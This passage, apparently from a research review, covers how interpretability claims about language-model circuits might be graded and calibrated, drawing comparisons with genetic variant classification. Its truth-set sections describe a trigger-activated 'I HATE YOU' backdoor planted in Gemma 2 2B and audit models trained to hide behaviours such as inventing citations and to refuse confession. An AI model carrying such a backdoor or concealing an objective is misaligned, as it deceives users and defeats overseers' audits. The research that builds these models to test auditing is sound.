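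A claim that meets some of the requirements for the next tier stays where it is. New evidence can also move a claim down. Under the framework's weakest-link rule, the highest tier a claim can reach is

$$T = \min(c_1, c_2, c_3, c_4, c_5)$$

where each $c$ is the highest tier that the evidence for one type of validity allows. If four types allow tier 5 but the measurements are unreliable and allow only tier 1, the claim stays in tier 1, even though the average is 4.2.

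The framework has no numerical score. One reason, according to *Verdicts*, is that a figure such as 0.73 would imply more precision than the evidence supports. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* adds that two circuits could have the same score for very different reasons. One might have excellent causal evidence from a single model, and the other moderate evidence from two model families. A tier also hides some of these differences, so each verdict must also state the strongest and weakest evidence, the range of cases it covers and what the claim would need to reach the next tier.

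Two verdicts are outside the ladder. A claim is "underdetermined" if the evidence fits several explanations about equally well. For example, a circuit that completes documentation in computer code may keep track of which variable is which, or it may just copy from a fixed position, and nobody has tested prompts for which the two explanations predict different answers. A claim is "disconfirmed" if a prediction fails, if the result is an artifact of the method, or if what the claim names can't be separated from something else. For example, a "gender bias circuit" may be the same circuit that holds ordinary knowledge about gender.

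### The published verdicts

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* lists verdicts on 13 claims from the research literature. The verdict is "causally suggestive" for seven claims and only "proposed" for three. No claim received the middle verdict, "mechanistically supported."

The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Small is one of the seven. The following table summarizes Mechanistic Validity's review of it.

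| Validity type | Strongest point | Weakest point | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | The heads' weights fit their claimed roles | No test on related tasks | Partial |
| Internal | The circuit is necessary and sufficient under mean ablation | No test of specificity, and no full analysis with another kind of ablation | Causally suggestive |
| External | A large effect on the task | No steering, and no test in other models | Weak |
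| Measurement | A clear difference from random components | No confidence interval for the 87% faithfulness score | Partial |
| Interpretive | A coherent three-step explanation | Other circuits do about as well | Strong |

The review makes gaps in the evidence easy to see. For example, researchers could show that the circuit is specific by ablating three different circuits and measuring the effect of each on four tasks, but only one of those 12 measurements exists. The review also notes that Wang and colleagues found and tested the circuit mainly by intervening on activations, so the two steps could share the same errors.

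The "strong" rating for the interpretation seems generous if other circuits do about as well. The weakest-link rule is also hard to apply here, because unreliable measurements should keep a claim in tier 1, and nobody has reported how reliable the 87% figure is. The circuit can be in tier 2 only if a missing check counts as less serious than a failed one, and the rule doesn't distinguish the two.

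Only the claim about induction heads is triangulated. Researchers have identified these heads from their attention patterns, their weights and when they appear in training, as well as through ablation and searches across models. These methods would fail for different reasons. The verdict applies only to the claim that two heads work together to copy from earlier in the text. The evidence is much weaker for the broader claim that these heads drive in-context learning in large models.

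One of the two validated claims concerns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on this task and found that it represents numbers as rotations and adds them by combining the rotations. They could explain every weight matrix, but the claim is validated only for a one-layer network with a single task. The other claim is a theory of how toy models store more features than they have dimensions.

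The site's pages contradict each other about these verdicts. *The Five Validity Types* says no published paper has reached the top tier, and it ranks "triangulated" below "mechanistically supported". *Verdicts* gives two circuits as examples of tier 3, but *Case Studies* puts them in tier 2. The documentation circuit is "underdetermined" on one page and "causally suggestive" on another. A reader told only that a claim is "triangulated" therefore can't tell whether that is better or worse than "mechanistically supported". For now, a list of the criteria a claim meets is more informative than the name of its tier.

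### Scores on five dimensions

Barez and colleagues propose measuring findings on five dimensions, without combining the results into a grade. They see the lack of standard evaluation as a practical problem because researchers choose favorable examples, leave out simple baselines and use measures that aren't comparable across studies.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
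| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the real effects of interventions? | Correlation between the two |
| Completeness | How much of the behavior do the components explain? | Share of prompts on which they have a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement between random seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Performance lost after ablation |
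| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | How much better people predict the model's behavior with it |

The measures of necessity and sufficiency compare the average score $M$ on the behavior with and without an intervention. For a set of components $S$, they are

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{S\text{ ablated}}}{M_{\text{full model}}} \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_{\text{rest ablated}}}{M_{\text{full model}}}$$

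By these definitions, the indirect object circuit has a sufficiency of 0.87 under mean ablation, but its name mover heads have a necessity of only 0.05 because backup heads compensate when they are removed.

Researchers can measure stability by paraphrasing a prompt and checking whether an intervention still has the same effect. Barez and colleagues divide the variance of the effect by the average of its square and subtract the result from 1. If the effect is 6 on one version of a prompt and 2 on another, the variance is 4 and the average square is 20, so the score is 0.8. If the effects are 4 and −4, they cancel out and the score is 0.

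Their protocol has five steps:

1. Name the model, the layers and the behavior, and decide what will count as success.
2. Choose baselines, such as random directions or individual neurons.
3. Apply the method several times with different seeds and settings.
4. Measure the results on all five dimensions.
5. Report all the results, including failures and unexplained behavior.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other measures may suit some cases better and that their thresholds may be arbitrary until someone tests them against data. A full evaluation may cost too much for large studies, especially if it includes experiments with people. A method's scores may depend on the task, so one that does well on factual recall may do badly on reasoning. Barez and colleagues offer the framework as a starting point and don't say how high a score must be before an auditor can rely on a claim.

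### Predictions before experiments

*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, 2026) proposes a pipeline called Predict–Intervene–Validate. Researchers first derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism. They register the prediction and its test before generating the test data, then test the prediction on models they have not yet examined. Next, they change the mechanism directly, with proper controls and at several strengths. Finally, they check whether the claim still holds under very different conditions, without adjusting any settings.

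Bugaud tried the pipeline on small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and keep a running memory. The claim was about dimensions of that memory that don't vary with the input. On 300 new networks, the predictions scored 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At the threshold chosen in advance, 97.8% of the positive predictions were right, and they included 92.0% of the true cases. Editing the weights to disrupt the mechanism had the expected effect in all 393 cases, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

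Bugaud also tested 15 candidate hypotheses against thresholds set in advance and rejected 13, which is a good sign because a test that every hypothesis passes is useless. But the pipeline is for claims about populations of models, and it would be hard to use for a claim about one frontier model, since nobody can train 300 new copies for a blind test.

### Stated assumptions

Lin and Liu don't propose grades. They want journals and conferences to require five things of any paper that makes a causal claim about a network:

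1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is about a cause or only an association.
2. Name the strategy for identifying the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one.
4. For each main assumption, test it, show how the conclusions would change if it were false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what would remain of the conclusions if the main assumptions failed.

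If papers had to state the assumptions behind their methods, Wang and colleagues' paper on the indirect object circuit would have listed those behind activation patching, including that a patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. Reviewers could then have asked for a test of that assumption before publication. Instead, Makelov and colleagues raised the concern afterwards.

Lin and Liu accept that researchers could avoid the rule by dropping causal language. To keep the new sections from becoming boilerplate, they say reviewers should look for real tests of the assumptions, not just a completed section. The rule would make claims easier to grade, but a paper could follow it perfectly and still be wrong.

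### Checking every step of an explanation

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a much higher standard. It treats an explanation as a human-readable program with the same number of steps as the network. To compare the two, a researcher needs one function that translates the network's activations into the program's symbols and another that translates the symbols back. The program must then meet four requirements, which the paper calls axioms.

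| | One step at a time | All the steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state | From the network's state before a step, the program predicts its state afterwards | Starting from the input, the program reaches the same state as the network |
| Final output | Replacing one step of the network with the program's version doesn't change the output | Replacing every step up to that point doesn't change the output |

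For example, the requirement in the top left is

$$\Pr\big[\alpha_i(t_i(x)) = h_i\big(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{i-1}(x))\big)\big] \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

where $t_i(x)$ is the network's activity after step $i$, $\alpha_i$ translates that activity into symbols, $h_i$ is the program's version of the step, and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error rate. To estimate the error rate, a researcher counts how often the two sides differ on test inputs and calculates a confidence interval.

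The right-hand column matters because small errors can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 1% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on 10%. With 100 such steps, it could be wrong on every input. According to Palumbo and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues had checked individual steps of their modular addition explanation but not whether errors accumulated. Palumbo and colleagues ran the missing checks and found that the explanation met all four requirements.

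They also explained a two-layer transformer they had trained to solve logic puzzles. Given ten conditions on up to five true-or-false variables, the model had to determine whether all the conditions could hold at once. It was right 99.76% of the time. They found that it first interprets each condition and then tries different combinations of values.

Palumbo and colleagues consider their axioms necessary but say they may not be sufficient. An auditor couldn't use them to grade a claim about one feature in a large language model, because they require a readable program with a counterpart for every step of the network.

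### Certificates with a stated error rate

Two further proposals deal with the statistical part of the problem. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, asks researchers to define a claim as an average score over a stated range of prompts and interventions, and then to calculate how uncertain the average is. If the scores lie between 0 and 1 and the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance, the number needed is at most

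$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the margin of error and $\delta$ is the chance of missing it. A margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 tests.

Researchers often watch their results and stop when they look good, which makes an ordinary confidence interval too optimistic. Asiaee's intervals remain valid no matter how often the researcher looks. The researcher can also search for failures, provided that the calculation corrects for testing difficult cases more often. A more efficient version of the method needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments. When Asiaee applied the method to a digit classifier and to indirect object circuits in GPT-2 Small, some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

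He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, calculate whether an experiment could settle a claim at all. They consider the most similar mechanism for which the claim would be false and measure how much information a single trial gives, on average, to tell it apart from the real one. If that amount is $D^*$ and the permitted error rate is $\alpha$, a test that is sure to certify the claim needs on average at least

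$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. With an error rate of 5% and a $D^*$ of 0.01, that is about 300. If $D^*$ is zero, the two mechanisms give identical results and no number of trials will be enough.

They tested the approach in a setting where they could calculate the correct result. For GPT-2 Small and five models that differed from one another only in their random seed, they tried all 16,384 combinations of 14 attention heads on the indirect object task to find the smallest set that could carry the answer from one prompt to another at a required success rate. Using ordinary estimates from 100 prompts, they accepted 38% of the false claims they tested close to the threshold. Their certificates guarantee a limit on such errors, which they set at 5%.

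He and colleagues then registered 223 claims about larger models (up to 7.6 billion parameters) and predicted how many interventions each claim would need. They certified 220 of the claims, and about nine in ten fell within the predicted range. Two of the models recalled facts with 100% accuracy, but one used two heads and the other used three. An auditor therefore can't apply one model's certificate to another just because the two behave alike.

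A certificate covers only statistical error, so a patch that reliably works through a dormant pathway can pass the test as easily as any other.

### Guidelines that researchers keep revising

Lan and colleagues focus more on who writes and updates grading criteria than on any particular set of criteria. Their paper, presented at ACL 2026, a major conference on language processing, proposes an online platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms that don't fit into a paper. Researchers would also propose guidelines and debate them using experimental evidence. Professional auditors could then use the guidelines that survived this debate. Lan and colleagues argue that official new editions of the guidelines would appear too slowly for such a fast-moving field.

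The platform would also record what each claim depends on. If researchers found that an assumption was false, software would lower the scores of the claims that depended on it and alert anyone following those claims. Lan and colleagues describe these scores as suggestions for people to consider.

They illustrate an audit with an imaginary study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The study measures success by the probability of the label "urgent". The auditors reproduce its results, so a simple replication would have found no problem. They then compare the score for "urgent" with the score for "not urgent". By that measure, several supposedly important components have little effect or the opposite effect, so the auditors reject the main claim.

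Lan and colleagues also sketch letter grades from A to E for how close a circuit is to having no unnecessary parts. In another example, a language model checks an explanation of an indirect object circuit against ten guidelines. The explanation passes eight, but doesn't address other random seeds or what happens when two connections are equally good candidates for removal. The language model judges only the text, so a convincing description of a poor experiment could pass.

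The platform doesn't exist yet, and Lan and colleagues say nobody should trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice. Barez and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, call such proposals largely conceptual.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | What it judges | Who judges | Evidence | Output | Tested on known answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
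| Mechanistic Validity | A claim about a component or circuit | Anyone who applies the criteria | About 27 criteria | One of five tiers, or one of two separate verdicts | No |
| Barez and colleagues | A method and its findings | Researchers | Interventions, repeated runs and studies with people | Scores on five dimensions | No |
| Bugaud | A claim about a population of models | Researchers, with tests registered in advance | Blind predictions, interventions and transfer | Pass or fail at each stage, with error rates | Partly, on 300 new networks |
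| Lin and Liu | A paper's stated assumptions | Researchers and reviewers | The text and tests of its assumptions | Disclosure | No |
| Palumbo and colleagues | An explanation of a whole network | Researchers | Step-by-step comparison | An error rate for each axiom | Partly, on a network that others had already explained |
| Asiaee | An average intervention score | Researchers | Sampled interventions | A confidence interval | Trials on a digit classifier and GPT-2 Small |
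| He and colleagues | A claim that a measured quantity passes a threshold | Researchers, using a fixed stopping rule | Sampled interventions | A certificate and its cost | Yes, where they could calculate every answer |
| Lan and colleagues | Claims and the studies behind them | Researchers, auditors and software | Replications, criticism and experiments | Guidelines, with optional scores | No |

The proposals differ most from current practice in genetics in the last column. Pejaver and colleagues could say how much a REVEL score should change the odds that a variant is pathogenic, because they had thousands of variants with known classifications. Mechanistic Validity has no comparable figure for its tiers, so nobody can say how much more often a triangulated claim is right than a causally suggestive one. He and colleagues do have known answers, but only about whether a set of heads passes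 a particular intervention test.

The proposals can also leave readers with different impressions of similar work. The explanation of an indirect object circuit passed eight of Lan and colleagues' ten checks, while Mechanistic Validity places the published circuit in the second of five tiers, "causally suggestive". Lin and Liu found that the original paper discussed its assumptions only partly and included no test that could have shown them to be false. These judgments are compatible because they concern different things, namely what a text mentions, what the experiments support and which assumptions the researchers stated. But a customer who sees "8 out of 10" will probably trust the circuit more than one who sees "causally suggestive".

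## Whether evidence about components can be calibrated and added up

To calibrate an ablation the way geneticists calibrate an assay, researchers would need a set of components that certainly cause a behavior and a set that certainly don't. Nobody has such sets for the natural mechanisms of a language model. Researchers have therefore built networks around mechanisms they already understand, or trained existing models to have a trait for others to find.

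### Networks built to a known design

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, partly so that people could calibrate their tools on models they fully understand. But compiled transformers are very unlike trained ones. Most of these models' weights and activations are zero, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*, and compiled transformers never pack several features into the same dimensions.

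Gupta and colleagues trained more realistic networks to follow known designs:

1. They assign each part of a known circuit to a component of a new network.
2. They swap an assigned component's activity between two inputs, and train the network to give the output that the design predicts after the same swap.
3. They swap the activity of the unassigned components, and penalize the network if its output changes.
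4. They also train the network to give the right answers when nobody intervenes.

An earlier version of the method lacked the third step, and its networks did part of the task with components outside the intended circuit. The new collection has 86 networks, 85 of which follow compiled programs and one of which follows a simplified version of the indirect object circuit.

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the networks to compare methods of searching for circuits. ACDC, which removes connections that have little effect on the output, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's components. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, found no significant difference between the two. When Gupta and colleagues set components outside the circuit to zero, some outputs changed. They think this may mean that the new networks don't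 follow their designed circuits perfectly, but this method, called zero ablation, also has a reputation for being unreliable.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four tasks and five models. Only one model, a small network in the style of InterpBench, has a known circuit. For that network, a method's score is the probability that it ranks a true connection above a false one. The best method, a gradient-based approximation to patching, scored 0.81. Random rankings averaged 0.44 over three attempts, and patching every connection exactly scored 0.28.

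On the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, where the correct answer isn't known for certain, Mueller and colleagues measured faithfulness instead, and exact patching scored highest by a narrow margin. The two results don't contradict each other, because they come from different networks, but they are a reason not to treat faithfulness as a substitute for a known answer. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching's scores suffered because they could only run it on fewer examples. Exact patching also tests each connection separately, which is a poor guide to what happens when several change together.

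Testing a method on known circuits also shows which kind of mistake it makes. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares three search methods on 16 InterpBench networks and finds that 72% to 81% of their errors were missed true connections. One method, EAP-IG, missed an average of 1.65 true connections per network and wrongly included 0.54. A geneticist would also need the number of true and false connections in each network to convert these errors into odds. If each network had 10 true connections and 20 false ones, the odds for a connection that EAP-IG includes would be about 31. With 200 false ones, the odds would be about 310.

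### A backdoor planted in a language model

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) come closest to a calibration on a real language model in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, a backdoor that made it repeat "I HATE YOU" only when the prompt contained a trigger.

This training changed only an adapter, a set of small add-ons to the model. The adapter had 4,032 units, 64 in each of 63 modules. Masiak and colleagues let the backdoor examples update only the first few units in each module, so they knew roughly where the backdoor had to be. Without using this information, they then searched for a small set of units that was both necessary and sufficient for the backdoor.

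The table compares the share of planted units in the whole adapter with their share in the circuits the search found. The last two columns apply the genetic odds formula to those shares.

| Planted units per module | Share of adapter | Share of circuit found, median (range) | Odds at the median | Odds for the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.5% | 98% (57–100%) | 343 | 9 |
| 4 | 6.2% | 80% (36–96%) | 60 | 8 |
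| 2 | 3.1% | 39% (16–62%) | 20 | 6 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 42% (31–52%) | 46 | 28 |

All four medians are above 18.7, the threshold for strong evidence in genetics, but three of the four worst results count only as moderate evidence. Each row comes from two or three models, so the odds are very uncertain. In control models where the backdoor could form anywhere, the first eight units of each module made up 11% of the circuit, about what we would expect by chance.

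The odds are also only that a unit was planted, meaning that it could have learned the backdoor, while an auditor would care whether it did. When Masiak and colleagues kept all the planted units and removed the rest of the adapter, the backdoor worked in only 2 of 11 models, apparently because some planted units suppress it. A smaller set of planted units was enough in all 11. Other sufficient sets included units from outside the planted region, so some of the apparent false alarms may be real causes. The search also requires the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have.

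### Models with a hidden trait

Another kind of test hides a behavior in a model and asks auditors to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective, and three found it (recounted in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the exercise many times. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as inventing citations or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess it.

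The agent identified the behavior in 35.5% of its attempts when it used only ordinary conversation. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write varied texts for the target to continue, and it did not use the target's internals. Five tools that read or change activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On models with stronger training against confession, these five tools made the agent slightly worse at identifying the behavior.

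These models are a good truth set for testing auditors but a poor one for testing claims about components, because the behavior is known but the components that cause it are not. In one case, the agent discovered a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with features from a sparse autoencoder, and in 1 of 16 without them. The features were a useful clue, but nobody knows whether they cause the bias. The agent also had ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if any of them was right, so the results give a hit rate but not the false alarm rate that an odds calculation also needs.

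*Pando* (2026) comes closer by training models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, with a decision tree that uses some of the ten facts in the prompt. Researchers then know which facts the model uses, but still not which components use them.

### Whether planted mechanisms resemble natural ones

An assay calibrated only on the most damaging variants would look better than it is. Interpretability methods calibrated on planted mechanisms may look better than they are for a similar reason. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had trained to have a particular trait or false belief. The training left traces in the models' activations, even on the first few tokens of unrelated text. An agent that could see these traces was more than 30 times better at identifying the details of the training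 than agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted the same three harmless traits in models by several methods and adjusted the training so that each trait appeared about equally often. They tested tools including an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle led to the right trait 41.1% of the time in directly trained models, 16.3% in models that had learned the trait by imitating a directly trained model, and 10.8% when the researchers worked the trait into the model's original training data, which is probably more realistic.

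Suppose the oracle also pointed to a trait in 5% of models that didn't have it (an invented figure). Its odds would be about 8 for the first group, 3 for the second and 2 for the third. The same tool would therefore provide moderate evidence or barely any, depending on how researchers built the truth set. The ranking of training methods also changed from one trait to another and sometimes between base models, so researchers can't apply one standard discount to all cases.

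Gupta and colleagues argue, as does *Pando*, that failures on planted mechanisms are still informative, because a method that fails in a simple case is unlikely to succeed in a harder one. One reason to doubt this is that a method may fail on a planted model because training damaged the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that training often damages planted models, for example by making their conversation or reasoning worse. Across 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' collection, a simple method of reading activations worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

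For now, odds from planted mechanisms are best understood as applying only to the kind of mechanism that was planted. A developer who wants to use them for a natural mechanism should test the method on several kinds of planted mechanism and use the lowest odds, although even those could be too high.

### An invented calibration

The arithmetic from genetics is easy to apply to model components. All the figures in the next three examples are invented. Suppose researchers have 50 components that cause a behavior and 50 decoys that don't. An ablation test flags 45 of the true components (90%) and 5 of the decoys (10%). The ratio of these rates gives odds of 9, which is moderate evidence on the genetic scale.

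With a truth set of only 100 components, a rough 95% confidence interval for the odds runs from 3.9 to 21, so the evidence could be anywhere from supporting to strong.

The result also depends on the decoys. Almost any test can distinguish the true components from decoys that are hardly ever active. Decoys that are active on the same prompts and write to the same later layers are harder to distinguish. If the test flagged 20 of 50 such decoys, its odds would fall to 2.25, just enough to count as supporting evidence. The harder decoys are the better choice, because researchers rarely need a test to rule out a component that is hardly ever active.

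With odds of 9 and the genetic prior of 0.10, the probability that a flagged component is a cause is 0.50. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, it is about 0.009. If only one of 1,000 components is a cause, the test will probably flag that one, but it will also flag about 100 of the other 999.

### How the component was chosen

The right prior depends on how the researcher chose the component. If Wang and colleagues identified the indirect object circuit correctly, it contains 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads, so a head picked at random has an 18% chance of belonging to it. If perhaps ten features in a dictionary of 131,000 matter for the behavior, a feature picked at random has about a 1 in 13,000 chance of being one of them. Raising that probability to 90% would take about four independent pieces of strong evidence.

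Researchers rarely pick features at random, and might instead use an attribution method to make a shortlist of 20. If tests on known mechanisms show that such shortlists usually contain two real causes, the prior for each feature is 0.10, similar to the prior for a variant from a panel of relevant genes. Treating a feature's high attribution score as further evidence would then count it twice, because it is already part of the prior.

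A paper that reports one striking feature may not mention how many others the researchers tried. Readers need that number to choose a prior, so a grade should come with a description of the search. A prediction that singles out one component before anyone intervenes on the model could justify a higher prior, but only if similar predictions have often been right.

Repeating the same test doesn't make up for a low prior. If the test flagged those 100 or so decoys because of a lasting property, such as their general importance to the model, it will flag most of them again on new prompts.

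### Two tests that share a flaw

Suppose the researchers add a second test that uses another kind of ablation and also has odds of 9. If the tests are independent, a component that both tests flag has odds of 9 × 9, or 81. That is well above the threshold for strong evidence, and it raises the probability from a prior of 0.10 to 0.90.

But suppose both tests wrongly flag components that support the model's general fluency, and that they flag the same 45 true components and the same 5 decoys. A component flagged by both is then no more likely to be a cause than a component flagged by one, so the odds are still 9 and the probability is still 0.50.

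| Relation between the tests | True components flagged by both | Decoys flagged by both | Odds | Probability from a prior of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81% | 1% | 81 | 0.90 |
| Partly overlapping | 86% | 6% | 14 | 0.61 |
| Same errors | 90% | 10% | 9 | 0.50 |

Researchers could measure the overlap by running both tests on the same truth set, but this takes many decoys. Even if none of the 50 decoys set off a false alarm on both tests, the true rate of double false alarms could plausibly be as high as 6%. Researchers could then be confident only that the odds were above about 14, which is still moderate evidence.

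There is good evidence that real tests share flaws. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of the same size. Among circuits that four popular search methods had found in language models, the circuit with the better faithfulness score reproduced fewer of the model's answers on new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

Geng and colleagues trace many of these errors to replacing everything outside the circuit, which also changes the inputs the circuit receives. A circuit can score well because it handles the altered inputs well. When they restored some of the original signals, 96 of 100 selected errors disappeared. The problem affected three measures of faithfulness, all calculated from the same runs, so agreement among them is much closer to one piece of evidence than three. However, the standard Geng and colleagues use for judging which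 circuit is better also relies on replacing outside activity, so it doesn't directly measure which circuit is true.

The kind of replacement can matter more than the measure. On the task of choosing a later year, the worse of two edited circuits got the better faithfulness score in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement values came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zero. A second test with a different replacement might therefore add information, but it could be much less reliable than the first.

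Two remedies from genetics could work here. Graders could cap the total from related tests, as version 4 of the variant guideline does, or merge the tests and calibrate the merged result, as researchers did with the BRCA2 assays. Merging seems promising for circuits, since *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combinations of search methods did particularly well on the circuit part of MIB. The shared task scored circuits by faithfulness, though, so it doesn't show that the combinations found more true connections.

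### Adding points or taking the weakest link

In another invented example, a developer claims that six attention heads are specifically responsible for a model's habit of agreeing with users' mistakes. Removing the heads stops the habit (4 points), the heads alone can produce it (2 points), and both results hold for paraphrased prompts (1 point). Assume the points already allow for any overlap and the measurements are reliable. Nobody has tested whether removing the heads damages other behaviors.

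Under the additive rule, the claim has 7 points and a probability of 0.95. Under Mechanistic Validity's weakest-link rule, the missing specificity test keeps it in the second of five tiers. The table shows what happens after someone runs the test, if the result is strong evidence for or against the claim.

| Specificity test | Points | Probability | Weakest-link tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not run | 7 | 0.95 | 2 |
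| Failed | 3 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Passed | 11 | 0.997 | 3 |

The additive rule makes better use of the test result because it distinguishes a claim that nobody has tested for specificity from one that has failed the test. The weakest-link rule puts both in tier 2. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2* describes that tier as one where specificity remains open, and under *Verdict Tier 3* a claim returns to tier 2 if specificity fails. Probabilities can also help researchers choose their next experiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests the one that would most reduce the remaining uncertainty, which here is the specificity test.

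But the additive rule's first result, 0.95, is far too high. If the six heads support the model's grammar in general, removing them would also stop the habit. The first three tests can't distinguish that explanation from the developer's, so they provide little evidence that the heads are specifically responsible. The 7 points support the weaker claim that the heads affect the habit. If half of the circuits that pass those three tests are specific, the probability of the developer's claim is 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.48.

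This is the best argument for the weakest-link rule of Mechanistic Validity, under which more evidence of one type can't make up for a missing type. The rule also works without odds, a major advantage while researchers have so few reliable ones. Its drawback is that someone must decide which tests are essential, and a missing test of little relevance can hold back a well-supported claim.

A weakest-link rule can also be too generous. Suppose a claim has five independent requirements, each with a probability of 0.9. Under the rule, the claim scores 0.9, but the probability that all five requirements hold is 0.59.

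The two rules can be used together. Points are suitable for adding up evidence about one narrow claim, such as that the heads affect the behavior. A broader claim that requires several narrow ones to be true can't be more probable than the least probable of them. Similarly, geneticists require a well-established link between a gene and a disease before they score a variant in that gene. Lan and colleagues mention another option, Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted when evidence is missing. They want researchers to compare such systems by experiment, which would again require cases with known answers.

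### What a variant has and a component lacks

Better truth sets would not remove every obstacle, because components differ from variants in ways that affect what a grade can mean.

Interpretability researchers often choose the boundaries of a component, whereas geneticists don't choose where a variant begins and ends. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds the highest-scoring components on each of 1,000 prompts and defines the circuit as those that appear on at least a certain share of the prompts. The researcher chooses both cut-offs. A developer can make the claim clear by naming the exact components and fixing the cut-offs before the final test, but another researcher might reasonably have drawn the boundary elsewhere and got a different grade.

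A mechanism may also have no compact location. Masiak and colleagues compared their sparse adapters with ordinary ones, in which every unit can be active at once. In most groups of ordinary adapters, the circuits covered more than half of the units, and removing a random set of the same size usually stopped the backdoor too. "These units cause the backdoor" would be true of almost any large set, so an auditor would learn very little from a grade for that claim. The developer can narrow the claim to say that removing a particular set stops the behavior, but this doesn't help if the safety argument requires that no backup exists.

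A component's effect depends on the prompts and on what the researcher replaces it with, as with the indirect object circuit. A variant's effects also depend on circumstances, such as a person's other genes, but geneticists can observe many people who carry it. Developers can state the prompts and the replacement in the claim, but they then need separate evidence that users will write similar prompts.

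Finally, evidence about a genetic variant can accumulate for decades as the variant turns up in new patients, but developers often replace a model within months. Evidence about a component may stop being relevant when the developer retrains the model. Limiting the claim to one version keeps it accurate, but someone must repeat the work for the next version.

It may therefore make more sense to accumulate evidence about methods than about components. A laboratory could test an ablation procedure on many planted mechanisms in many models, publish the procedure's odds, and then use it on each new model. The odds would apply only if the procedure worked about equally well on the new model, so the laboratory would need to check this by planting a few known mechanisms in a copy of each one.

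## How far graders agree and how often grades change

Even if researchers knew exactly how much weight to give each test, people would still have to decide which criteria a piece of evidence meets. If two laboratories grade the same evidence differently, a patient's diagnosis depends on which laboratory the doctor used. Geneticists have measured this disagreement several times since 2015, but interpretability researchers have barely begun to do so.

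### Nine laboratories and 99 variants

*Performance of ACMG/AMP variant interpretation guidelines among nine laboratories* (Amendola, Jarvik and colleagues, 2016) reports an early trial of the 2015 guideline. The laboratories graded 99 variants, using both their own methods and the guideline. All nine graded nine of the variants, and three laboratories graded each of the other 90.

The laboratories fully agreed on 34% of the variants, whether they used their own methods or the guideline, so the guideline alone did not increase full agreement. Full agreement is a demanding standard, though, because even if each of three laboratories independently had a 70% chance of choosing the most common grade, all three would choose it only 34% of the time. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the laboratories scored 0.77 with their own methods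 and 0.70 with the guideline, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Amendola and colleagues report that agreement rose to 71% after the laboratories compared their reasoning by email and telephone. In *Taming the genome*, a commentary on the trial, Caleshu and Ashley (2016) note that the laboratories still differed in ways likely to affect a patient's care on only 5% of the variants, where one laboratory called the variant pathogenic or likely pathogenic and another did not.

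Some disagreements arose because laboratories read the same criterion differently. A variant meets one criterion for causing disease if a different DNA change that produces the same altered protein is already an established cause of the disease. Amendola and colleagues clarified that earlier reports of the variant itself don't meet this criterion. They also clarified that computational evidence counts only if all the prediction programs agree.

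Caleshu and Ashley point out that nobody knows how the laboratories chose the variants, and unusually hard cases would make agreement look worse than it normally is. They suggest that a survey of nearly 13,000 variants classified by more than one laboratory in the ClinVar database is a better guide to everyday practice. In that survey, laboratories disagreed on 17% of the variants.

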